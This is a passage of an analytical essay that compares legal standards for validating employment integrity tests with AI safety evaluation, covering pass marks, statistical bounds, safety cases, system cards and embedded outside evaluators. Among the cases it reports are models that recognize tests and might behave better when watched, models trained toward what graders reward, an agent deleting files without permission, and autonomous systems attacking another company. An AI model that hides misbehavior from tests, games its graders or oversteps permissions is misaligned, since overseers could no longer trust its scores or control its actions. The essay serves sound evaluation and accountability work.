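Specific questions still did better than general ones. A standard personality questionnaire, which covers broad traits such as agreeableness, predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation. Of 88 correlations between its traits and the models' behavior, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Each of these comparisons is within a single model, so they can't show whether a model that claims to be honest is more honest than one that doesn't. They do show that a developer should ask about specific conduct and then test that conduct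 in a separate conversation.

### Models that recognize a test

An applicant always knows that an integrity test is a test, but an AI model may have to infer this from clues, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a company with an invented name. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

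*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one of each, the best model tried would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models were better at recognizing tests of agents than tests in ordinary chat. Current models are much more capable than the ones in the study.

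Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 80% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehavior will be 1%. Running more trials would not correct this error, but building tests from real conversations, as in OpenAI's simulation of deployment, can reduce it by making the tests harder to recognize.

A model can recognize a test without acting differently in it, just as an honest person can. Evaluators therefore have to measure both recognition and any change in behavior. They can give a model the same task twice, once with signs that someone is watching and once without, and compare the results. Ulurmak and Kurban describe studies of this kind and ask that any claim about evaluation awareness specify the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring method. Without those details, "the model knew it was being tested" could mean that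 it mentioned the possibility once in a thousand trials.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Applicants learn from friends and earlier applications what employers want. Reinforcement learning can teach a model what a grader rewards, because it repeatedly scores the model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Graders usually reward what the developer wants, so a model that aims to do the task well may behave identically to one that aims for a high score.

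Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it chose. Later versions chose what the grader wanted more often.

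The experiment used artificial beliefs and covered one training run, and safety training might have changed the result. But if more training of this kind makes a model more interested in its grader, the training that improves its work could also coach it for the test. A high score would then be weaker evidence that the model behaves well when no one is grading.

### Training to the test

A developer can go further and train a model on cases like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models with a test that uses fictional dilemmas to tempt a model into misbehaving. The training improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. The score might have reflected something about a model's general conduct before the training, but afterward it mostly reflected how the model handled that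 kind of dilemma.

Other training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, although it had practiced a different task. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. So a better score after training is not necessarily a sign of coaching, since a student who learns algebra also does better on an algebra test. Evaluators can tell the difference by using a second test that played no part in the training and looks quite different from the first.

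A developer can spoil a test by using it to choose among versions of a model, even if it never trains on the test. Suppose it makes 20 versions that all misbehave in 2% of cases, and gives each the same kind of 500-question test. By luck, the best version will typically fail about 5 questions instead of 10. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it will report a rate of about 1%, half the true one. A fresh test would correct this, but only once, because a developer that keeps making versions until one passes the fresh test is again using a test to choose among versions.

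Publishers of integrity tests had a similar problem with copies of their questions, but they could assume that most applicants had not practiced on those questions. An AI developer has to track which tests have influenced the model, including tests that others have published and discussed online, since those discussions may be in the training data.

### What an employer could never do

Employers can't change an applicant's character after a bad score, but a developer can retrain a model. Retraining is a great advantage if it removes the cause of the misbehavior, but it creates a serious danger if only the signs disappear. This is why the separate audits in Anthropic's study are valuable.

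A developer can also repeat a test as often as it likes. An applicant who finds an unattended wallet in the interview room will be suspicious of a second one, but a model can face each situation in a new conversation with no memory of the last. This lets evaluators change one clue at a time and see which ones affect its behavior.

Repeating the same test doesn't remove its errors, though. Suppose the employer gives the 1,000 applicants two different tests, each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Then 32 thieves and 38 honest people will fail both, so 46% of those who fail both are thieves, up from 17% with one test. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 17%. Ten honesty tests with the same artificial style are therefore much less useful than two that differ in style, setting and grader.

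Finally, a developer can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or measure the activity of its internal components and look for patterns that accompany deception. Outside evaluators often can't make these measurements. Kocielnik and colleagues note that the tools for them don't work on proprietary models, whose internals outsiders can't reach.

The polygraph was also an attempt to look inside the test taker. The signal it recorded often accompanied lying, but it also accompanied fear, and examiners could rarely check their conclusions. A pattern inside a model could mislead in the same way. It might appear whenever the model writes about deception, including in a detective story, and be absent when the model deceives someone in an unfamiliar way. Ulurmak and Kurban call for researchers to validate such internal signs before anyone treats them as measures of safety.

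Developers are in a better position to do that than polygraph examiners were. They can train a model to keep a secret, give the model to a team that doesn't know it, and see whether the team can detect it from the internal signs. They can also check how often the same signs appear in models with no secret to keep. Those studies would still leave some doubt about models that learned to deceive without being trained to, because their internal signs might be different.

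## Pass marks, better alternatives and how many trials are enough

A developer with a sound test still has to decide what score is good enough for release. Employment law treats that as a separate question, and employers with valid tests have lost cases because they couldn't justify their pass marks. A U.S. District Court found that the Delaware State Police's applicant test, the Alert, was valid and reliable, but that its pass mark was too high. A mark between 66% and 70% would have been reasonable.

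Under section 5(H) of the *Uniform Guidelines*, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, a cutoff score should normally be "reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency within the work force". An employer therefore has to work out what people who do the job acceptably would score. Under the EEOC's (2000) text of the rule, employers that rank applicants by a properly validated test may set a higher cutoff if people below it would have little or no chance of a job anyway.

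### A pass mark in the middle of a crowd

The Second Circuit barely accepted the contents of New York City's 1979 police exam, and it rejected how the city used the scores. The city ranked applicants by score, took as many as it needed from the top, and set the pass mark at 94 out of 100 so that everyone else would fail. Under the court's decision, *Guardians Ass'n v. Civil Serv. Comm'n* (1980), a pass mark that produces a racial disparity should generally have some independent basis. An employer can use a criterion study, a professional estimate of the ability the job requires or, at the very least, a natural gap in the distribution of scores. It can also hire from the top down if each extra point predicts better work, but the city had no such evidence for its ranking or its pass mark.

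Chance variation in scores made the problem worse. If a person would answer a share p of similar questions correctly, the typical error in a score on n questions is about √[np(1 − p)]. For a score of 94 out of 100, that is √(100 × 0.94 × 0.06), or 2.4 points, which matches the court's figure. An applicant who scored 94 could plausibly score from 89 to 99 on an equivalent exam. By the same arithmetic, someone who averaged 94 over many equivalent exams would fail about 39% of the time, and someone who averaged 91 would pass about 19% of the time.

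Every exam has errors like these, and the court accepted pass marks in general but objected to where the city had put this one. Of all applicants, 29% (10,731 people) scored within two points of 94, where an even spread of scores would have put only about 1,800. The court suggested asking more questions, choosing questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones, or drawing names at random from everyone who reached a properly set mark. The city had already accepted a lottery for ties. More than 2,000 people had scored 97, and each academy class had room for slightly more than 400.

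A release rule for an AI model can have the same fault. If a developer requires 94 acceptable responses out of 100 and its model produces exactly 94, the result hardly distinguishes that model from one whose true rate is 91%. The developer should run more trials or set the pass mark above the rate it needs in use.

### How fast a transit officer has to run

In 1991 the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA), which runs Philadelphia's transit system, hired the exercise physiologist Paul Davis to design a fitness test for its police. Mansmann's (1999) opinion in *Lanning v. SEPTA* describes how Davis set the pass mark. He rode the trains with officers for about 20 hours and asked 20 experienced officers what the job required. They thought it reasonable to expect a mile in full gear in 11.78 minutes, but Davis rejected that standard because he believed anyone could meet it.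 He first favored an aerobic capacity of 50 milliliters of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, then decided that this would exclude too many women. He settled on 42.5, which corresponds to running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes.

In 1993 and 1996, 55.6% of male applicants and 6.7% of female applicants passed, an impact ratio of 0.12. Five women who failed sued in 1997, and so did the Justice Department. SEPTA's own record hurt its defense. Many serving officers had failed the fitness test, and SEPTA had promoted or commended some of them. A clerical error had also led it to hire a woman who failed the run, and she became a decorated officer and one of its two defensive tactics instructors.

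After the lawsuits began, SEPTA's statisticians reported that officers with higher aerobic capacity made more arrests. One of them testified that because arrests rose steadily with fitness, any pass mark could be justified. The trial judge ruled for SEPTA, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, reversed. It held that under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a pass mark with a disparate impact must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question". Evidence that fitter officers perform better can show that fitness is related to the job, but it doesn't identify the minimum fitness the job requires, so an employer could use the same evidence to defend a mark that excluded almost every woman.

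Judge Weis, dissenting in *Lanning*, argued that employers should carry a lighter burden when public safety is at stake. The majority replied that its standard already took safety into account, because an officer who endangers the public is not doing the job successfully.

The trial judge heard more evidence and ruled for SEPTA again, and this time the appeals court agreed, two to one. Barry (2002), in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*, pointed to a study of 12 job standards. People who passed the run had success rates of 70% to 90% on these standards, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. The women argued that the mark could not be a minimum if some people below it could do the job. Barry answered that by this logic even a 1% chance of success would be enough. She accepted instead that an applicant is qualified if they are likely to be able to do the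 job.

That meaning is sensible, but the study doesn't support 42.5 in particular. Suppose applicants' capacities are spread evenly from 30 to 55, and their success rate rises steadily from 0% at 30 to 100% at 55. Three pass marks would give these results.

| Pass mark | Success rate of people who fail | Success rate of people who pass | Success rate exactly at the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 70% | 40% |
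| 42.5 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 45 | 30% | 80% | 60% |

Each pass mark produces the same gap of 50 percentage points. To choose among them, SEPTA needed to decide what success rate the job required and find the capacity at which applicants reached it.

Judge McKee, dissenting from Barry's opinion, similarly objected that the majority had called 5% to 20% too low and 100% too much to ask without explaining where between them the line belonged. He also noted that officers with a capacity below 37 had averaged 13.6 arrests, almost the same as the 13.9 for officers at 48 or above. SEPTA tested applicants up to two and a half years before they started work and did not test them again before they began patrolling. Cascio and Aguinis report that employees' best performance correlates only slightly with their typical performance, which is another reason not to rely on one fast run.

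### Who has to look for a better alternative

An employer that justifies its test can still lose at the third step of a disparate-impact case if another practice would serve it equally well and do less harm. McKee thought SEPTA had such an alternative. It could require the run at graduation from the police academy, which would give women time to train and ensure that every officer met the standard just before going on patrol. The majority rejected this because the delay would raise costs and make recruitment harder to plan. It also noted that nearly all the women who trained could pass after moderate training, and thought they could reasonably do that before applying. McKee had the better argument about safety, since the public needs officers to be fit when they start patrolling. But if an alternative has to be as cheap and convenient as the original, an employer can often defeat it.

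The law is also inconsistent about who has to look for alternatives. Under section 3(B) of the *Uniform Guidelines*, the employer should investigate them as part of its validation study, but under the statute the worker has to demonstrate one. The Office of Legal Counsel would make that harder by letting the employer win whenever an alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

An employer doesn't have to find the least harmful selection procedure. The trial judge in *Guardians* had ordered New York to adopt a procedure with "the least adverse impact" on minority applicants. The Second Circuit struck out that requirement because choosing people at random would always have less impact than an exam with a disparate impact, so the order would have prohibited every such exam.

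For AI, the corresponding extreme is never to deploy the system, which prevents all its failures, so a rule that required the least harmful option would forbid every deployment, even those that do much more good than harm. A workable rule would compare the system only with less dangerous arrangements that could do substantially the same work. For a coding agent that sometimes deletes files, one option is a different model that deletes fewer. Another is narrower permissions, so that the agent works on a copy of the project and a person approves any change to the original. Narrower permissions are often the better choice because they limit the damage even if the model performs worse than it did in tests. However, approvals take time, and people get into the habit of clicking "yes". If neither option reduces the risk enough, the developer should not deploy the system for that work.

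The developer should have to make this comparison, as an employer should under section 3(B). The developer knows which models it has and how they did in testing, while a customer who has lost files usually can't test an alternative. A company that builds a product on the model should make the same comparison for permissions, because it knows which ones its product needs.

### What a clean test run proves

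Suppose the developer decides that the agent may delete files without permission in no more than one task in 1,000. It runs 3,000 test tasks and sees no such deletions. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

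With n = 3,000, the bound is one in 1,000, so the clean run is only just compatible with 1,000 unauthorized deletions in a million tasks.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The actual rate may be far lower, or even zero, because the bound only rules out higher rates. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this test 5% of the time. The bound no longer holds if a developer repeats the whole test until it gets a clean run, since the same system would pass at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

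A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. An agent that fails once in 3,000 tasks fails a third as often as the developer allows, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. A longer test that accepts a few failures can pass more good systems and fewer bad ones. If the developer runs 10,000 tasks and accepts up to four failures, the same agent passes about 76% of the time, while one that fails once in 1,000 tasks passes only about 3% of the time.

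The formula treats each trial as new evidence, but test tasks often resemble one another. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations, each repeated 100 times with small changes in wording. If the agent always does the same thing in a given situation, the developer has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. In less extreme cases, statisticians use an effective number of trials:

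effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of trials per situation and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same situation. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 trials to about 275, which gives a bound of 1.1%. A clean run provides no way to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. The safest remedy is to test many different situations rather than repeat a few.

A change in how people use the system can also weaken the bound. Suppose only 100 of the 3,000 tasks gave the agent a reason to delete anything. The bound for those tasks alone is about 3%. If such tasks later make up 30% of the agent's work, the clean run is compatible with failures in 0.9% of all tasks, or 9,000 in a million. If attackers search for requests that make the agent fail, the developer can learn very little about how often it will fail from a bound based on ordinary requests.

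### Where a threshold comes from

This arithmetic doesn't show that one failure in 1,000 is acceptable. Fewer failures are better at every level, so a developer that cites only that fact is in the same position as SEPTA in 1999. It needs a reason for its pass mark that comes from the work. A company that expects a million tasks a year and can restore files from backup 100 times a year needs a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show. The developer could also base the pass mark on how often competent programmers delete files they shouldn't, which is closer to section 5(H).

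Developers' safety frameworks specify when a model needs stronger safeguards, mostly by setting thresholds for what it can do rather than how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in March 2025, set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Both companies worried that AI could speed up AI research so much that new risks would appear faster than people could manage them.

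Describing a threshold in terms of real work is better than using an arbitrary test score. But the worry explains why there should be a threshold, not why it should be set at the level of an entry-level researcher or a mid-career assistant. Both companies still had to decide which test results would show that a model had reached it. Caution works in the opposite direction from a test of conduct, because the danger here is underestimating the model. A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should therefore apply the stronger safeguards.

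Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that engineering standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. They know of no such standard for the most advanced AI, so developers have to decide how much checking is enough. To see what a numerical target would require, they examined part of a safety case arguing that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If doubts about the components are independent, 95% confidence in that part requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With only 95% confidence in each, confidence in that part would fall to about 70%.

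Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% when the components include judgments about the future. A case with several separate arguments for the same conclusion might do better, because one could fail without invalidating the others. A developer could also make a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of a specified amount of damage, and support it with more confidence. Making such a claim is usually more honest than calling the risk "acceptable" without a number.

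### Using a system before the evidence is complete

Section 5(J) of the *Uniform Guidelines* lets employers keep using a test that isn't yet fully validated if they already have substantial evidence that it is valid and, where feasible, are running a study that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. If the study doesn't show that the test is valid, the employer can't use section 5(J) as a defense.

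Staged release is the closest practice in AI. A developer gives a system to a small group, watches what happens, and then expands access. The bound can help set the size of each stage. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a first stage of 10,000 tasks could plausibly produce about 10 failures, so the developer should go ahead only if it and its users can tolerate that many. If it monitors all 10,000 tasks and finds no failures, the new bound is three in 10,000, and a second stage of 100,000 similar tasks could produce about 30. If even one failure would be intolerable, a small first stage is not enough protection, and the developer needs to narrow the system's permissions so that the failure is impossible.

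A developer can learn more from staged release than an employer can from interim hiring, because the employer never sees how the people it rejected would have worked. But early users bear the risk of the system's failures, so section 5(J)'s conditions are a reasonable minimum. The developer should have substantial evidence before the first stage and a dated plan for collecting the rest. It should also state in advance how many failures would make it withdraw the system, because a company with paying customers will be tempted to raise the number later.

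## Written records and independent checks

A developer that promises to withdraw a system after a set number of failures can quietly raise that number later, unless it has put the promise in writing where outsiders can read it. Employers may be similarly tempted to loosen their standards when a validation study turns out badly. The *Uniform Guidelines* limit this by specifying what an employer must record.

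### What a validation report must contain

The rules are in section 15 of the Guidelines, which the EEOC's *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016) prints in full. The section marks 34 items as essential for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. If an employer leaves one out, the agencies treat the report as incomplete unless the employer shows that it couldn't get the information or that the item is irrelevant to its study.

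Several of these items would expose faults described in earlier sections:

- The employer must include the instructions it gave to raters. Albemarle's report would have had to show that supervisors were asked only who "did a better job".
- It must print the uncorrected correlations beside any it has adjusted for restricted range or unreliable ratings. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary left the uncorrected figures out, and psychologists relied on it for more than 20 years.
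- It must explain how it set its pass mark. For New York's 1979 police exam, the honest explanation was that the city had enough applicants at 94 and above.
- It must name the alternatives it investigated and report what it found.

The employer must also give the name, address and telephone number of someone who can answer questions about the study.

A report can satisfy all of this and still be wrong. The essential items don't include how the employer checked its data for accuracy or, in a criterion study, how reliable the test was. The rule on source data offers better protection because it requires the employer to keep each person's test score and performance measures, along with the ratings each rater gave. The employer doesn't have to submit these records with the report, but an enforcement agency can ask for them and redo the analysis.

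### Reputation is no substitute

Section 9(A) in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No assumption of validity* (2000) lists what an employer may not offer in place of evidence of validity, including the reputation of a test, its author or its publisher, the test's name, promotional literature, figures on how many employers use it, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers and consultants. A bad test can have all of these. Employers bought millions of integrity tests a year at a time when most of the research on them came from the tests' publishers.

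AI companies use the same substitutes. A vendor may point out that half the country's large hospitals use its system, or that distinguished researchers tested it. A developer may report a high score on a benchmark with "honesty" in its name. Under section 9(A), that would count as an assumption of validity based on a label.

Professional supervision can't replace documented evidence of validity, though good people are more likely to make good tests. Section 9(B), which FindLaw also reproduces, encourages employers to have professionals supervise their hiring methods and lets the agencies give some weight to careful development.

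Buying a test doesn't relieve an employer of the duty either. Section 7(A), in FindLaw's *Use of other validity studies*, allows employers to rely on a publisher's research in some circumstances but leaves them responsible for complying with the Guidelines. It advises them to check before buying that the necessary evidence exists and that the publisher will provide it. This makes sense because only the employer knows what the job is.

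A hospital that buys an AI system should get the same promise in its contract, but the hospital can't document how the developer trained the model or what went wrong in testing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that developers supply a safety case for the model itself, which customers could build into a case for their own use. They note that developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide one. Until those developers do, holding only the hospital responsible would mean demanding evidence it can't get.

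### How lawsuits checked the reports

Errors in a report can go uncorrected for years if no one with opposing interests reads it. In a discrimination lawsuit, the workers' lawyers can demand the employer's records and hire an expert to review them. Under federal court rules, experts paid to testify must disclose the data behind each opinion, their fee and any recent testimony in other cases. Each side's lawyers then question the other side's expert, and if the case is decided without a jury, the judge must explain the decision.

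This process revealed facts that the employers had no reason to publicize. The Chicago paramedics' case revealed that the test's designer had collected supervisors' ratings and then set them aside. At the Atlas trial, the company's expert had to admit that he knew little about the workplace. SEPTA's own figures showed that its least fit officers made almost as many arrests as its fittest. The rulings are public, so other employers can learn from them.

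But a court examines a test only if somebody sues, and litigation is slow and expensive. The Chicago women failed their exam in 2004 and won on job-relatedness in 2016. New York's teachers sued in 1996, and the court ruled against the first version of the LAST in 2012. Many cases settle before a judge rules on the test. A settlement may compensate the people who sued, but it can leave everyone else unsure whether the test was valid, especially if the terms are confidential.

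Some of the studies were also done only because of the lawsuits. Albemarle hired its psychologist four months before trial, and SEPTA's statisticians analyzed arrests after the women had sued. Both employers knew what result they needed, and an expert hired by the workers also knows which result would help them. Judges can discount studies written for court, but they have no way to get the results a neutral researcher would have found years earlier.

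Secrecy is harder to deal with, because publishing a test's questions can ruin the test. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), a labor dispute rather than a discrimination case, a union wanted to see the aptitude tests that had kept some of its members out of better jobs. The company offered to show the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union, who would keep them secret. The union refused, and the Supreme Court held that the company did not have to give them to the union directly. A good compromise for AI tests, too, is to have the other side choose a reviewer who can see everything but must keep some of it confidential.

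### A system card read as a validation report

System cards are the closest thing AI developers have to validation reports, but the two are still far apart. Desai and colleagues found that the only bias benchmark Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its 2026 system card, was accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. An employer that wants to use the model to rank job applicants might treat that score as its evidence.

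| Item in a validation report | What a BBQ accuracy score offers |
|---|---|
| Full description of the test | Enough, because the questions are public |
| Description of the work | Nothing. The questions are short passages about people like Maria and John, not job applications |
| The criterion and how it was measured | Nothing. The score compares the model's answers with an answer key, not with later decisions about applicants |
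| Results for each group | Something, if the developer reports each kind of bias separately |
| Reason for the pass mark | Nothing. An accuracy of 95% doesn't reveal how often the model would rank applicants unfairly |
| Records behind the averages | Something, if the developer releases the answer to each question |

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since a developer writes a single card for all its customers and can't analyze each customer's work. The employer would have to supply the description of the work and the criterion, as it does for any test it buys. But the developer could supply the other items.

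The uncertainty in a test score is one of the easiest things to add to a written record. If a model answers 95% of 500 questions correctly, its true rate could plausibly be between 93% and 97%, so a successor that scores 96% may be no better. Few benchmark papers report this uncertainty, so a developer that reports results the usual way will probably leave it out.

Answers to individual questions would reveal more than the averages do. The older model got 25 questions wrong and the newer one 20. The newer model may have fixed five errors and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 20 and made 15 new ones. The average is the same either way, but the second case is much riskier for a customer whose staff have learned to watch for the old errors.

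*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that developers and researchers publish test records in a standard form, each containing the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. The accompanying archive covers more than 160,000 questions, with 11 to 252 models tested on each dataset. Such records can show when a test has stopped being useful. The paper's example is RealToxicityPrompts, which by 2023 could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT but was still widely used after 2024.

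One objection to publishing test questions is that they end up in training data. The paper describes this problem as manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated tests. That is probably right for most benchmarks, but less so for a deception test that works only while models haven't seen it. Developers of such tests could follow section 15's rule on source data by keeping every record and showing it to a reviewer entitled to ask.

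A card published on release day can't include what happened afterward, so someone has to add that later. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual misbehavior shows that a developer can.

Developers also write longer risk reports, which can have similar gaps. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One piece of evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Section 15 would expose faults like these by requiring a description of the sample and the instructions to raters.

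METR could judge the report partly because it had information the public did not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Safety cases and what they borrowed

A safety case has to state what follows from the test results, which a system card leaves readers to work out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format with three parts. The claim might be that a coding agent will not delete a customer's files without permission. The evidence might be 3,000 test tasks without such a deletion. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it has to show that the tasks resemble the customer's work and differ enough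 from one another to count as separate trials.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aerospace and car making have since adopted them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI developers and researchers use the name but omit much of the method. In the older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash during tests. They also criticize a published template for a cyberattack safety case because it puts evidence directly beneath a claim with no argument connecting the two. They fear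 that such documents could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company has already decided to do.

Lee and colleagues give the best answer to this criticism, though they were not replying to it. An aircraft engineer works from a specification and knows many of the ways a part can fail, whereas an AI developer trains a model on an enormous amount of data and discovers afterward what the model can do. The company that uses the model may not control when it changes. An AI safety case therefore has to depend more on tests and comparisons, and it has to be updated continually.

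The two papers agree that a safety case should change with the system. They differ mainly over how much a record of development can prove. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer could change its training methods to limit a model's knowledge of how to make weapons. Such a change is worth recording, but the developer still has to test whether it worked. The record becomes more valuable when tests are unreliable. If a model may recognize tests, a reviewer needs to know whether the developer trained it on similar cases and what its graders rewarded, which nobody can reliably work out from the finished model.

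Barrett and colleagues worry that a good safety case is no longer a sign that its writers understood the system. Writing one used to require that understanding, but staff in a hurry can now have an AI system write a coherent one. The researchers propose that the person who approves a release also state what they understand, backed by tests of whether they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and challenge it. Courts have long used cross-examination as a rough version of such tests. The researchers worked out their proposal for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on decision makers.

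### When the evidence expires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on impact* (2024) allows an employer to keep using a validated test "until such time as it should reasonably be reviewed for currency". That wording is too vague for a model that its developer replaces every few months, though it may be good enough for a clerk's job that changes slowly.

The Guidelines are stricter about tests that employers use before the evidence is complete. The employer's records must state when the remaining study began, when it is expected to end, and what data it will collect. An AI certificate could similarly state an expiry date and the events that would end it sooner. Those events should include a new model version, broader permissions, a serious incident of the kind the certificate covers, and a measured failure rate well above the forecast.

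Feakins and colleagues discuss an influential proposal that already limits a safety case to a specified "deployment window". An expiry date protects customers against gradual changes that nobody notices, such as patients asking a hospital's system for advice it was never meant to give. A list of events that invalidate the certificate works only if the customer hears about them. If a developer replaces the model in May without telling the hospital, a certificate for the March version describes a system the hospital no longer uses. The contract should therefore require the developer either to report every change or to let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

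### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is developing a model or using it internally. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the argument, but the example supports it.

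In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but it can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

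METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much that distinction matters. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

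In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic did not keep this awkward finding from the public, although readers have to take much of the reasoning behind METR's work on trust.

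Redaction mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The difference may come from the subject, since a company's methods for speeding up research are among its most valuable secrets.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four outside groups. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Goodfire will analyze models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's task is the closest to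 checking a validation study. It will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviors such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication or make redactions, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

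In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but critics told NPR that the company's new safety program falls well short of that. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

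The restriction on conversations could do real damage, because an engineer's doubts about a safety test may not be in any record, and the engineer may not mention them with the company present. In the Chicago case, by contrast, the unused ratings were in the records, so a lawyer could find them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Workers' expert in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic | OpenAI | The workers |
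| Who can keep evidence from the public? | Anthropic | OpenAI can request redactions | The judge |
| Who can block a finding? | Nobody | OpenAI, if the finding rests only on what employees said | The judge, by excluding the testimony |

Embedded evaluators have some large advantages over an expert in court. They can catch a problem before it harms anyone, run their own experiments and look at models the public has never used. They also have less reason than a hired expert to exaggerate faults.

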